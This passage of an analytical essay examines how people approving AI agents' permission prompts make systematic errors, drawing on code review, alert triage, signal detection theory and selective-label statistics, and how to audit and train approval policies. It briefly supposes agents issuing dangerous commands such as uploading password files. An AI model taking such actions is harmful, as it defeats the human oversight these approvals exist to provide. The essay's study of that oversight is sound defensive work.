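Code review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 138 open-source projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of each change and whether the file was a test.

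Fregnan and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether reviewers also missed more faults in later files. They asked 106 participants to review five files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last, and randomized which bug went where. One bug was a boundary mistake that denied a discount to customers at membership level 2. 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it when it was in the first file, but only 18 of 50 (36%) did when it was in the last, which the researchers report as 64% lower odds of finding it.

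The other bug was a missing instruction that caused the program to charge the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. A file's position therefore seems to affect whether reviewers find some bugs, but the experiment does not establish that this is true of all bugs.

Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet about three quarters of them did not think a file's position had affected whether they found the bugs, so asking reviewers what influenced them would have missed this pattern.

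*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests. Developers later had to fix bugs involving 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. This is only weak evidence that reviewers overlooked the later files, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and they may be riskier for other reasons.

The same study found that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that a given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Files that received comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Commenting may still be useful, since complicated files probably attract both comments and bugs, but the number of comments is not a simple measure of how reliable an approval is.

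A permission prompt can also contain a long list of things to check, for instance when an agent joins several commands into one. People might miss a dangerous item more often if it comes last, but these studies did not test that.

### Who appears to have written the code

Reviewers are also influenced by what they know about the author. *Using research to make code review more equitable* (Murphy-Hill, 2022) reports that some groups of Google engineers faced more "pushback" than others. Pushback here means conflict that felt unnecessary while a reviewer was blocking a change. Such records cannot fully separate bias from real differences in the code.

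Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, avoided this problem by keeping the code the same. They asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four pieces of code, and randomly labelled each author as an entry-level engineer or a much more senior principal engineer. The label also stated whether the author had used AI.

Participants rated the same code as worse, less readable and less secure when its author appeared to be junior. The overall difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations, even though entry-level and principal engineers are far apart in rank. Participants wrote a similar number of comments in both cases. The experiment didn't ask them to approve or reject the code, so it doesn't show how often the author's apparent rank would have changed a decision.

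Reviewers may not realise they are using such information. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the authors' profile pictures, but only 2% said they had.

Hiding the author's name does not always help, because reviewers can often work out who wrote the code. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues used a browser extension to hide authors' names from 300 Google engineers during 5,217 reviews (*Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*). In ordinary reviews, the engineers still identified the author 77% of the time, most often from which part of the code had changed or what kind of change it was. They identified only 5% of authors in reviews of coding style, for which Google assigns reviewers at random.

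Anonymity had no detectable effect on the time engineers spent reviewing. Teams also did not later reverse more of the changes, which suggests the reviews were no worse. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not test whether anonymity reduced bias.

### Do people judge AI-written code differently?

The label about AI use had no detectable effect on ratings in the Microsoft experiment. Some participants may not have noticed it, but Butler and colleagues think the main reason is that nearly all participants used AI to write code themselves. They cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, in which only engineers who had not adopted AI rated colleagues who used it as less competent. This fits the idea that people distrust what is unfamiliar, although engineers who avoid AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

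Other experiments also suggest that a label alone has limited influence. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code that people had written, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped participants find faults.

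*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This is the opposite of what approver B does with unfamiliar requests. People who cannot follow a change may assume it is correct instead of refusing it.

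In surveys, however, reviewers say they are stricter with AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues asked 239 practitioners about AI-written and human-written pull requests, and 65% said they initially trusted the AI-written ones less. Forty-four percent said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept a change without more explanation if it had passed automated tests. They were less willing when AI had written the change. The gap was widest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does: 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. This reluctance might lead to false denials, but asking for an explanation is not refusing, and a reviewer may have good reason to ask. The researchers warn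 that the wording and order of their questions probably exaggerated the gap.

Reviewers' answers in these surveys contrast with the GitHub records, in which reviewers were approving agents' pull requests more readily than people's by mid-2025. The surveys and the records cover different people, so the contrast does not prove that reviewers misjudge themselves. But it is a reason not to rely on surveys to learn which way approvers err.

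### What a policy would learn from merge decisions

A team could train an approval policy on its past merge decisions. Suppose reviewers approve a change whenever they miss its fault, and the policy copies the majority answer for each fault in each situation. The policy would then learn these rules from the experiments above.

| Fault | Situation | Reviewers who missed it | What the policy learns |
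|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data in an error message | No special instructions | 97% | Approve |
| | Asked to focus on security | 54% | Approve |
| Weak password protection | No special instructions | 79% | Approve |
| | Asked to focus on security | 39% | Reject |
| Unchecked missing value | No earlier comment | 88% | Approve |
| | Comment on a similar bug | 38% | Reject |
| Boundary mistake | In the first file | 39% | Reject |
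| | In the last file | 64% | Approve |

The groups were small, so percentages near one half could cross it in a larger sample. Still, for three of the four faults, the policy's answer depends on how the review took place, even though the fault is the same. Reviewers in ordinary work often have no special instructions, so a policy may well learn to approve if its record omits the conditions of the review.

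The policy could also learn to favour senior authors. The effect on ratings was small, so this bias would mainly matter for borderline changes. Removing authors' names from the training data might not prevent it, because a model could infer the author from the files that changed, as Google's reviewers did.

A policy trained on recent reviews of agents' work would be more lenient than one trained on earlier reviews. The added leniency would be an improvement if the agents had become more reliable, but it would cause false approvals if reviewers had stopped looking closely. The merge record does not show which happened.

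A policy trained on reviewers' objections would learn little about dangerous commands, even if the objections were accurate. Khojah and colleagues cite research in which only 15% of the changes prompted by code reviews corrected what the code did, while most improved things like its structure or documentation. The policy would therefore learn mostly about code that is hard to maintain.

Merge decisions can also mislead because authors revise their code during a review. If a reviewer finds a password leak and the author removes it, the record shows a merged pull request. A developer who pairs that outcome with the original code would teach the policy to approve the leak the reviewer caught.

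## What alert triage shows about rare dangers and false alarms

Alert triage means sorting automatic warnings into those that need action and those that don't. In a security operations centre, a team watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a computer contacting an address that criminals use. An analyst then checks the records and either closes the alert or escalates it for investigation. Doctors do something similar when prescribing software warns them that two drugs interact. They either change the prescription or override the warning.

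Most alerts need no action. Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The centre's software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected with a successful attack. Closing an alert about a successful attack is like a false approval, because the danger continues, while escalating a harmless alert is like a false denial, because it takes time and prevents nothing.

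### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists analyse such decisions with *signal detection theory*, which separates two reasons for missing a danger. A person may have low *sensitivity*, meaning that dangerous and safe cases look much the same to them, or a high *criterion*, meaning that they require a lot of evidence of danger before they deny an action.

In the standard model, each request gives the approver an impression of danger, which the model represents as a number. Impressions of safe requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of dangerous requests follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′, which measures sensitivity. The approver denies any request whose impression exceeds the criterion c. The denial rates are then

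P(deny | dangerous) = Φ(d′ − c) and P(deny | safe) = Φ(−c),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The phone users in Groschupp and colleagues' study denied 55% of unnecessary requests and 8% of essential ones. These two rates give a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 1.4.

The refusal rate for dangerous commands is not enough to tell whether people have become worse at recognising danger or have raised their criterion for refusing. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and 5% after many prompts. Suppose they also refused 3% of safe commands at the start. By the end, they would still refuse 3% if they had become worse at recognising danger but kept the same criterion, and about 0.5% if they had only raised their criterion. Anthropic did not measure refusals of safe commands, so the experiment cannot show which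 of these happened.

### When leniency is rational

Let L be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the approver's evidence would appear with a dangerous request than with a safe one. An approver who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should deny when

L > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false denial / cost of a false approval),

where π is the base rate, as before. To see why, note that denying is the cheaper choice when the probability of danger times the cost of a false approval exceeds the probability of safety times the cost of a false denial. By Bayes' rule, the first probability divided by the second is L × π / (1 − π). Rearranging gives the formula.

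If 1% of actions are dangerous and both mistakes are equally bad, the approver should deny only when L is above 99. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial, the threshold falls to about 1, so the approver should deny even when the evidence is evenly balanced. The table shows the best possible results for an approver with a d′ of 2.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Cost of a false approval, relative to a false denial | Likelihood ratio needed to deny | Dangerous actions denied | Safe actions denied |
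|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The approver in the second row allows 90% of dangerous actions, yet no other criterion would do better given how bad each kind of error is in that row. Allowing each of them is still a false approval, but a high miss rate alone does not show that someone was careless. The same behaviour would be a serious error in the fourth row, where false approvals are 100 times as bad.

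The harm from a wrong decision also differs between requests. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes the general point for security alerts, where a missed attack and a needless investigation do unequal damage. An approver may reasonably be lenient about overwriting scratch files, but should require much less evidence to refuse a request to delete a live database. Using the same criterion for both produces a systematic error, even if the approver can tell danger from safety equally well in each case.

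The phone users were somewhat too lenient by this standard. Half of the requests with a known answer were unnecessary, so if both mistakes were equally bad, the right threshold was 1. The users behaved as if it were about 2.7. Under the bell-curve model, moving to the right threshold would have reduced their error rate only from 26.5% to about 22%, because most of their errors came from limited sensitivity.

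### Missing what is rare

People tend to miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rarer, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

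The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, the result suggests that it matters how often each kind of danger occurs, as well as how often danger occurs overall. A developer who refuses one agent request in fifty might still be unprepared for an attempt to upload passwords if that happens once in ten thousand requests.

Experiments that vary only how often dangers appear avoid the problem of harder items. In an email security experiment, each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, although each participant at that rate saw only about three attacks. In another experiment, people watched short clips from dashboard cameras. The share of hazards they missed was more than twice as high when hazards appeared in 4% of clips as when they appeared in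 half.

The formula predicts some of this. In the table, when misses and false alarms are equally harmful, lowering the base rate from 50% to 1% cuts the ideal approver's catch rate from 84% to 10%, even though the approver is just as attentive. This drop becomes an error when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does with email attacks and road hazards, and people still raise their criterion because danger is rare.

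Another possible cause is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and respond too fast. In some simple laboratory searches, participants caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. People watching road clips could also correct their last answer, but they still missed rare hazards. A brief delay in which a user could cancel an approval would therefore help with accidental clicks, but probably not with dangers the user never noticed.

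These experiments did not involve agent permissions, and Anthropic's did not vary how often dangerous commands appeared. The prevalence effect probably applies to permission prompts, since it occurs in tasks as different as inspecting luggage and reading email, but its size there is unknown.

Whether people miss a danger depends on how closely it resembles something safe, as well as on how rare it is. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* found that people were least accurate with the fraudulent emails that most resembled genuine ones. People's sensitivity therefore differs between kinds of danger, which matches approver B's trust in dangerous commands that look familiar.

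### What frequent false alarms do

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 99% of attacks and only 1% of harmless events. Among a million events, it flags 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless events, so 99% of its alerts are false. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising this problem and say that it is still a main cause of alert fatigue. They report that overloaded analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" when an AI requests approval may be coping in a similar way.

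Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured how 112 primary care clinicians responded to about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

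Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, so three more would correspond to a drop of about two thirds. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. For drug alerts, the estimated effect of repetition was at least as large, but it could have been due to chance once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Clinicians accepted few drug alerts overall, so the rate had little room to fall.

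After overriding a drug alert for a patient, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats, compared with 58.4% after accepting the first one. This could be habit, but a doctor who has a good reason to prescribe two drugs together will usually still have it next month. Ignoring reminders may also cause repeats, because an ignored reminder may well reappear at the next visit.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. Responses to six newly introduced reminders also showed no general decline over the following months, although a decline would be expected if exposure alone wore down attention. Ancker and colleagues attribute the problem to complex work combined with too many uninformative alerts. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, which did appear in the experiments on computer warnings.

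The researchers suggest that clinicians may be *probability matching*, which means responding to alerts at the rate that alerts are useful. If 10% of alarms are real, someone who does this responds to about 10% of them. When the alarms look alike, either ignoring them all or responding to them all works better than matching, unless the relative harm of misses and needless responses makes every strategy equally good. If the two mistakes are equally bad, ignoring every alarm is wrong 10% of the time, while matching is wrong 18% of the time. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless response, responding to all of 100 alarms gives a total loss of 90 units, compared with 189 for matching.

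Nobody checked whether the overrides in this study were right, so a low acceptance rate for drug alerts does not prove error, and neither does the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. A change in the rate can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate for drug alerts fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital withdrew irrelevant ones. If the withdrawn alerts made up half of the total and pharmacists had overridden all of them, the rate would have fallen by that much without pharmacists paying any more attention.

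Other hospital research has similar findings but relies heavily on reports from staff. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or switching them off. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, people described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. Permission prompts interrupt developers in the same way, because they appear when the agent needs an answer, whatever the developer is doing.

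### How analysts decide what is normal

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres. The title comes from an analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". But most of these alarms were what another participant called "benign triggers". The software had correctly detected what it was looking for, and the activity had a legitimate reason.

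One customer sold a product called a "drop table". Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because the same words form a command that deletes a table of data. The analysts could not switch the alarm off, since a real attack would look the same. Many agent requests are ambiguous in the same way. A command that deletes a folder can be destructive, but it is harmless if the folder holds temporary files that the user wants removed.

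Recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge that the alert may not contain. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and found that colleagues at the next desks had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another was misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because the customer kept different working hours. Developers have an advantage because they usually know their own project better than an outside analyst knows a customer's network.

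Incentives also affect the criterion. Analysts at outsourced centres told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalated many doubtful alarms to customers, partly because they feared looking incompetent or being fined. The customer then had to spend time on each one. A developer who denies an agent's request delays their own work, which pushes the criterion the other way. The analysts' caution is therefore a poor guide to how developers will behave, although both groups may be responding to whichever mistake would hurt them more.

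In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts six past cases from the analysts' own centre and compared their answers with its incident records. The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%), but could correctly explain only 22 of those 60.

All 12 analysts recognised that alarms from the company's own scheduled security scan were harmless. Three dismissed a case in which an infected computer had tried to contact the attackers controlling it. Analysts also tended to mistake harmless activity for a threat when it resembled an attack. This is some evidence that false denials follow a pattern, though the analysts were misled by a resemblance to danger, while approver B reacts to mere unfamiliarity. With only 12 participants, the differences in accuracy between cases could be due to chance. A third of the cases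 were real threats, far more than in ordinary work, where the prevalence effect may make analysts miss a larger share of them.

In one case, 11 analysts correctly dismissed an alarm about developers' network traffic, but only one could explain why the traffic was harmless. Some said it had felt normal. A policy could safely learn from this label, but an analyst who relies on what feels normal will also dismiss an attack that feels normal, and the record of past decisions does not show which labels depend on that feeling.

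### Policies trained on analysts' decisions

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes an imitation policy that the security company Sophos has deployed. The policy predicts whether an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, and if the predicted probability is low enough, it closes the alert before an analyst sees it. Its most important inputs are the shares of similar alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and across all customers.

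Over six months, the policy handled about 3.1 million alerts and reduced the number shown to analysts by 61%. To check for errors, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that the policy would have closed. From this sample, Turcotte and colleagues estimate that the policy would close 1.36% of the alerts that analysts would investigate (its false negative rate). This rate measures only agreement with analysts, so it doesn't count attacks that analysts would also miss.

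Later events provide a better test. In all but two cases, the security event behind a wrongly closed alert also set off other alerts, which the policy passed on. In the two exceptions, nothing else alerted the analysts. Turcotte and colleagues traced both failures to alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly, a mistake the policy had learned. Two cases are too few to show how common such failures are.

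Sophos says that customers report most wrong labels, so it can correct them before it next trains the policy. This check on human decisions probably works better for false alarms than for missed attacks, because customers receive the investigations that analysts open, whereas analysts simply close the alerts they consider harmless. Corrections can also come too late. Analysts' decisions reach the policy's running counts within five minutes, so a wrong label can affect the next similar alert long before anyone retrains the policy. Careless approvals affect Hedwig's count of prior approvals in the same way.

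Waiting for attacks to come to light is slow. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Outcomes are also an incomplete guide to danger. At least 27% of the alerts that Yang and colleagues analysed came from failed attacks. Labelling these alerts harmless because nothing happened would teach a policy to ignore attempts that might succeed next time. The same applies to a dangerous agent command that did no damage.

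Researchers can instead test policies on attacks whose details are already known. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) does this with a benchmark in which AI agents receive an alert, search the surrounding records and decide whether to escalate. The reference answers come from annotated attacks, so a policy gets no credit for repeating an analyst's mistake. According to the paper, existing automated methods have not reliably kept both missed attacks and needless escalations low.

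Imitation would work especially badly for clinical drug alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes models that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and use this to decide which ones to suppress. Researchers have shown that this is feasible, but only in single-site studies. Clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so a policy that copied their most common response would suppress nearly all of them, including those the clinicians should have heeded.

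### Judging a warning and judging a request

An alert appears because software has found something suspicious, whereas an ordinary permission prompt usually appears only because the agent has reached an action that needs permission. The research on false alarms therefore applies most directly to prompts that appear after a classifier has judged an action dangerous, as when auto mode returns to asking the user after repeated blocks. If most of those blocks are mistaken, users may learn to disregard them. The prevalence effect is a closer comparison for routine prompts, because the user is looking for a rare danger among unflagged requests.

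Analysts often get more than one chance to notice an attack. Yang and colleagues reconstructed an attack in which a single compromised server set off about 1,100 alerts, so closing any one of them would have mattered little. But a user may see only one prompt before an agent sends a password file to a stranger. The same miss rate per decision can therefore do more harm when people approve actions than when they sort alerts.

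But nearly all of those 1,100 alerts came after the attacker had broken in, whereas a user who denies a dangerous command prevents the harm. This makes each correct denial more valuable and each false approval more harmful. The formula therefore implies that approvers should require less evidence of danger to deny a command than analysts need to escalate an alert, if the base rate of danger is the same and a false denial does as much harm as a false escalation.

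## Measuring whether errors are systematic

A log of approvals and denials does not show which answers were wrong, so a developer needs audit labels for some of the requests. The developer first decides what counts as a right answer and which groups of requests to compare, then collects the labels and tests whether error rates differ between the groups. The groups should be fixed before anyone looks at the results, because comparing enough groups will turn up differences by chance.

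### Deciding what counts as right

A few fields have a perfect reference for identifying errors. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions that computers have solved, so they could tell for certain which moves were mistakes. Permission requests have no such reference, so the developer has to write down whose informed judgement counts as correct, what auditors may inspect, and what happens to cases the auditors cannot settle. For example, auditors might open every script that a command runs and ask the user what they meant the agent to do.

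An audit of approvals should also word its questions to ask for a judgement ("Should the agent have run this command?") rather than a fact ("Does this command delete files?"). *Judging facts, judging norms* warns that developers often assume factual labels are good enough for training a model to make judgements, and reports that the choice of label affects what automated systems decide.

Auditors make mistakes too. If an approver is wrong about 2% of requests and the auditor is independently wrong about another 2%, they will disagree on about 4%, and half of the approver's apparent errors will be the auditor's. A second auditor can recheck the disagreements, but this won't catch errors caused by a blind spot that the approver and the first auditor share, because they will agree on those requests.

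### Choosing the groups

Anderson and colleagues sorted the possible causes of error into the person's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the decision. For permission prompts, the evidence so far suggests comparing error rates between familiar and unfamiliar requests, between types of action, between early and late prompts, and between individual approvers. Each group needs separate rates for false approvals and false denials, because an approver can be too lenient with one kind of request and too strict with another.

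Familiar commands also tend to be shorter and safer than unfamiliar ones, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of familiarity, length and safety. Matched requests avoid this problem. For example, `npm test` and `node --test` run exactly the same tests in some projects, but many developers have seen only the first. A developer could show each command in two versions, one harmless and one where the test files upload passwords, with the relevant lines displayed in the prompt. These four prompts would test both halves of approver B's habit, including the denial of safe but unfamiliar actions, for which there is very little evidence.

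### Where audit labels come from

| Source | How it works | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Planted test prompts | The tool shows a request with a known right answer among real ones and never runs it | Mistakes about dangers that nobody thought to plant |
| The same request shown twice | The developer compares the approver's two answers | Mistakes that the approver makes both times |
| Expert re-review of a random sample | A specialist judges each request without seeing the original answer | Rare errors, and dangers that the specialist also overlooks |
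| Later outcomes | The developer checks whether approved actions did harm | False denials, and false approvals that did no harm or whose harm nobody noticed |
| Trial runs in an isolated environment | The developer runs the action on a copy of the system and records its effects | Harm that occurs only on the real system, and harmless actions that the user did not want |

Showing an approver the same request twice reveals inconsistency but not a stable bias. If an approver errs with probability e on some kind of request, two independent answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Approver A, who errs 10% of the time, therefore gives different answers 18% of the time, and so does approver B, who errs 90% of the time on familiar dangerous requests. An approver who allowed every one of those requests would look perfectly consistent. If people remember their first answer, repetition understates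 how random their answers are.

Planted prompts measure bias directly, but they make dangerous requests more common than in normal use. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the developer plants a dangerous one in every 50. The approver then sees dangerous requests about 20 times as often and, because of the prevalence effect, will probably catch a larger share of them. Planting one or two prompts for each of many people distorts the rate less than planting dozens for a few. The set also needs safe prompts, or an approver who denies everything will get a perfect score.

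Expert re-review can find dangers that nobody anticipated, but false approvals are hard to find among thousands of correct ones. Suppose a log holds 9,700 approvals and 300 denials. An expert might review all the denials and a random 5% of the approvals, so each false approval in the sample represents 20 in the log. If the expert finds three, the estimate is 60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175. Sampling more heavily from approvals that look risky helps, as long as every approval has some chance of selection and the calculation accounts for the unequal chances.

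Trial runs can expose dangers that aren't visible in the prompt or the command, such as a script that reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out. They also work for denied actions. However, the copy used for the trial may differ from the original. For example, a script that erases customer records does nothing visible to an empty database.

### How many labels are enough

For an error rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

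1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If an approver allows 90 of 100 planted dangerous commands, the estimated error rate is 90%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The formula for this margin fails when the approver makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. But an approver with a true error rate of 1% has only a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of making no errors in 300 prompts. So if there are no errors in 300 prompts, the true rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

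| Aim | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a rate near 90% to within 6 points | 100 |
| Measure a rate near 90% to within 3 points | 385 |
| Show that an error rate is below about 1% | 300 with no errors |
| Show that an error rate is below about 0.1% | 3,000 with no errors |
| Tell an error rate of 90% from one of 80% | About 200 in each group |
| Tell an error rate of 90% from one of 50% | About 20 in each group |

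The last two rows give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large biases like B's are therefore easy to find, but a small difference between two approvers may not be worth the effort of measuring.

A good overall result is weak evidence about a small group of prompts. If only 30 of the 300 prompts involve uploading passwords, finding no errors on those 30 shows only that the error rate for such uploads is below about 10%.

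Several answers from the same person also carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. The usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If 30 approvers answer ten prompts each and ρ is 0.2, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 107 independent ones.

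### Testing for a pattern

Suppose a group of approvers allows 16 of 20 familiar dangerous commands and 4 of 20 unfamiliar ones, with a different person judging each command. If familiarity made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. The error rate itself also matters, because a policy that copies the majority will learn to allow a dangerous command if more than half of approvers allow it. Here the 95% interval for the familiar commands runs from about 58% to 92%, so the policy would almost certainly learn to allow them.

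A developer who tests 20 groups, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about one false finding even if all errors are random. The developer can guard against this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, or by confirming a surprising result on new prompts.

Errors can also follow a pattern that nobody thought to test for. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) shows how to detect this, using 14 AI systems that sometimes had every fact right but still chose the wrong action. Of 53,382 such errors, 56% occurred in situations where at least seven of the systems failed. When the researchers shuffled each system's errors at random within fixed groups of situations, the share was 16%. All 14 systems failed in the same 141 situations, while the shuffled data predicted no such situations. A developer could run this test on several people who have answered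 the same requests, then look for what the requests most of them got wrong have in common.

Audit labels can also help explain the errors. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) presents a statistical model that separates blind spots, where a person cannot observe something important, from slips caused by carelessness or slow reactions. The model requires the right action in each case as an input, so it can only supplement an audit.

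### Denied actions leave no outcome

If a developer refuses `lsof -i :3000`, the command never runs, so no outcome can show that it was safe. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering it at a company that wanted software to decide on small loans. When the software would have rejected a loan that the loan officers had approved, repayment records showed whether the rejection would have been right, but there were no such records for applicants the officers had turned down.

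The missing outcomes limit how well we can compare a policy with the people it would replace. Suppose users deny 3% of requests, and the policy would allow two thirds of those, or 2% of all requests. If all of these are dangerous, they raise the policy's error rate by 2 percentage points relative to the users'. If all are safe, they lower it by 2 points. That 4-point range could be larger than the policy's whole error rate.

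One response is to use similar approved actions to estimate what denied actions would have done. This can fail if the approver knew something that isn't in the log, such as a colleague's warning that a server was in use. The denied actions were then more dangerous than the approved ones that look like them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such factors makes both the predictions and their evaluation misleading.

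It also fails if there are no similar approvals. Standard corrections assume that every kind of case has some chance of approval, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people reject some kinds every time. If no developer ever allows `sudo`, the log holds no outcomes for it. More recent statistical work has not removed these two obstacles, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that neither is present.

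A randomised experiment avoids part of the problem, as D'Amour explains in discussing work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 10,000 requests to each of two groups of approvers, and shows only the second group a description of what each command does. The first group approves 9,700 requests, of which 80 do harm. The second approves 9,720, of which 50 do harm. The second group therefore makes 30 fewer false approvals. It also approves 50 more harmless requests, and since both groups received about the same number of those, it makes about 50 fewer false denials. The developer can calculate these differences without knowing how many false denials either group made in total, but only if it finds out which approved actions did harm.

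The other way to get missing outcomes is to allow some doubtful actions on purpose. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) works out how a decision maker should weigh the harm this may cause against the benefit of knowing more later. In the simplest case, the best policy is lenient at first and becomes stricter as the decision maker observes more outcomes. For agents, the developer can make such experiments much safer by running denied commands in an isolated copy of the system to see what they do.

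### Predictable mistakes by judges and doctors

Economists have developed ways to detect systematic errors in decisions that nobody can rerun. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that some people are more lenient than others. Suppose two approvers each receive 1,000 requests at random. The lenient one approves 950, of which 20 do harm, and the strict one approves 900, of which 15 do harm. To test a policy, the developer takes the lenient approver's 950 approvals and removes the 50 that the policy rates as most dangerous. If 12 of those 50 did harm, only 8 of the remaining 900 did. The policy then outperforms the strict approver at the same approval rate, and the developer knows the outcome of every action counted.

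Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method "contraction" and tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. It works even when people relied on information missing from the record. But it cannot assess a policy more lenient than the most lenient person, and it becomes less reliable if the policy would allow many requests that that person denied.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied how doctors decide which emergency patients to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk, then looked at what happened when doctors' decisions departed from the predictions. Doctors tested many patients whose risk was predictably low, and those patients did not benefit. Doctors also left predictably high-risk patients untested, some of whom later died or suffered other serious harm. A doctor who simply tested too much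 or too little would have made only one of these mistakes. The untested patients' later health partly made up for their missing test results. Similarly, when a developer denies an agent's command and later runs it by hand, that can be evidence that the denial may have been a mistake.

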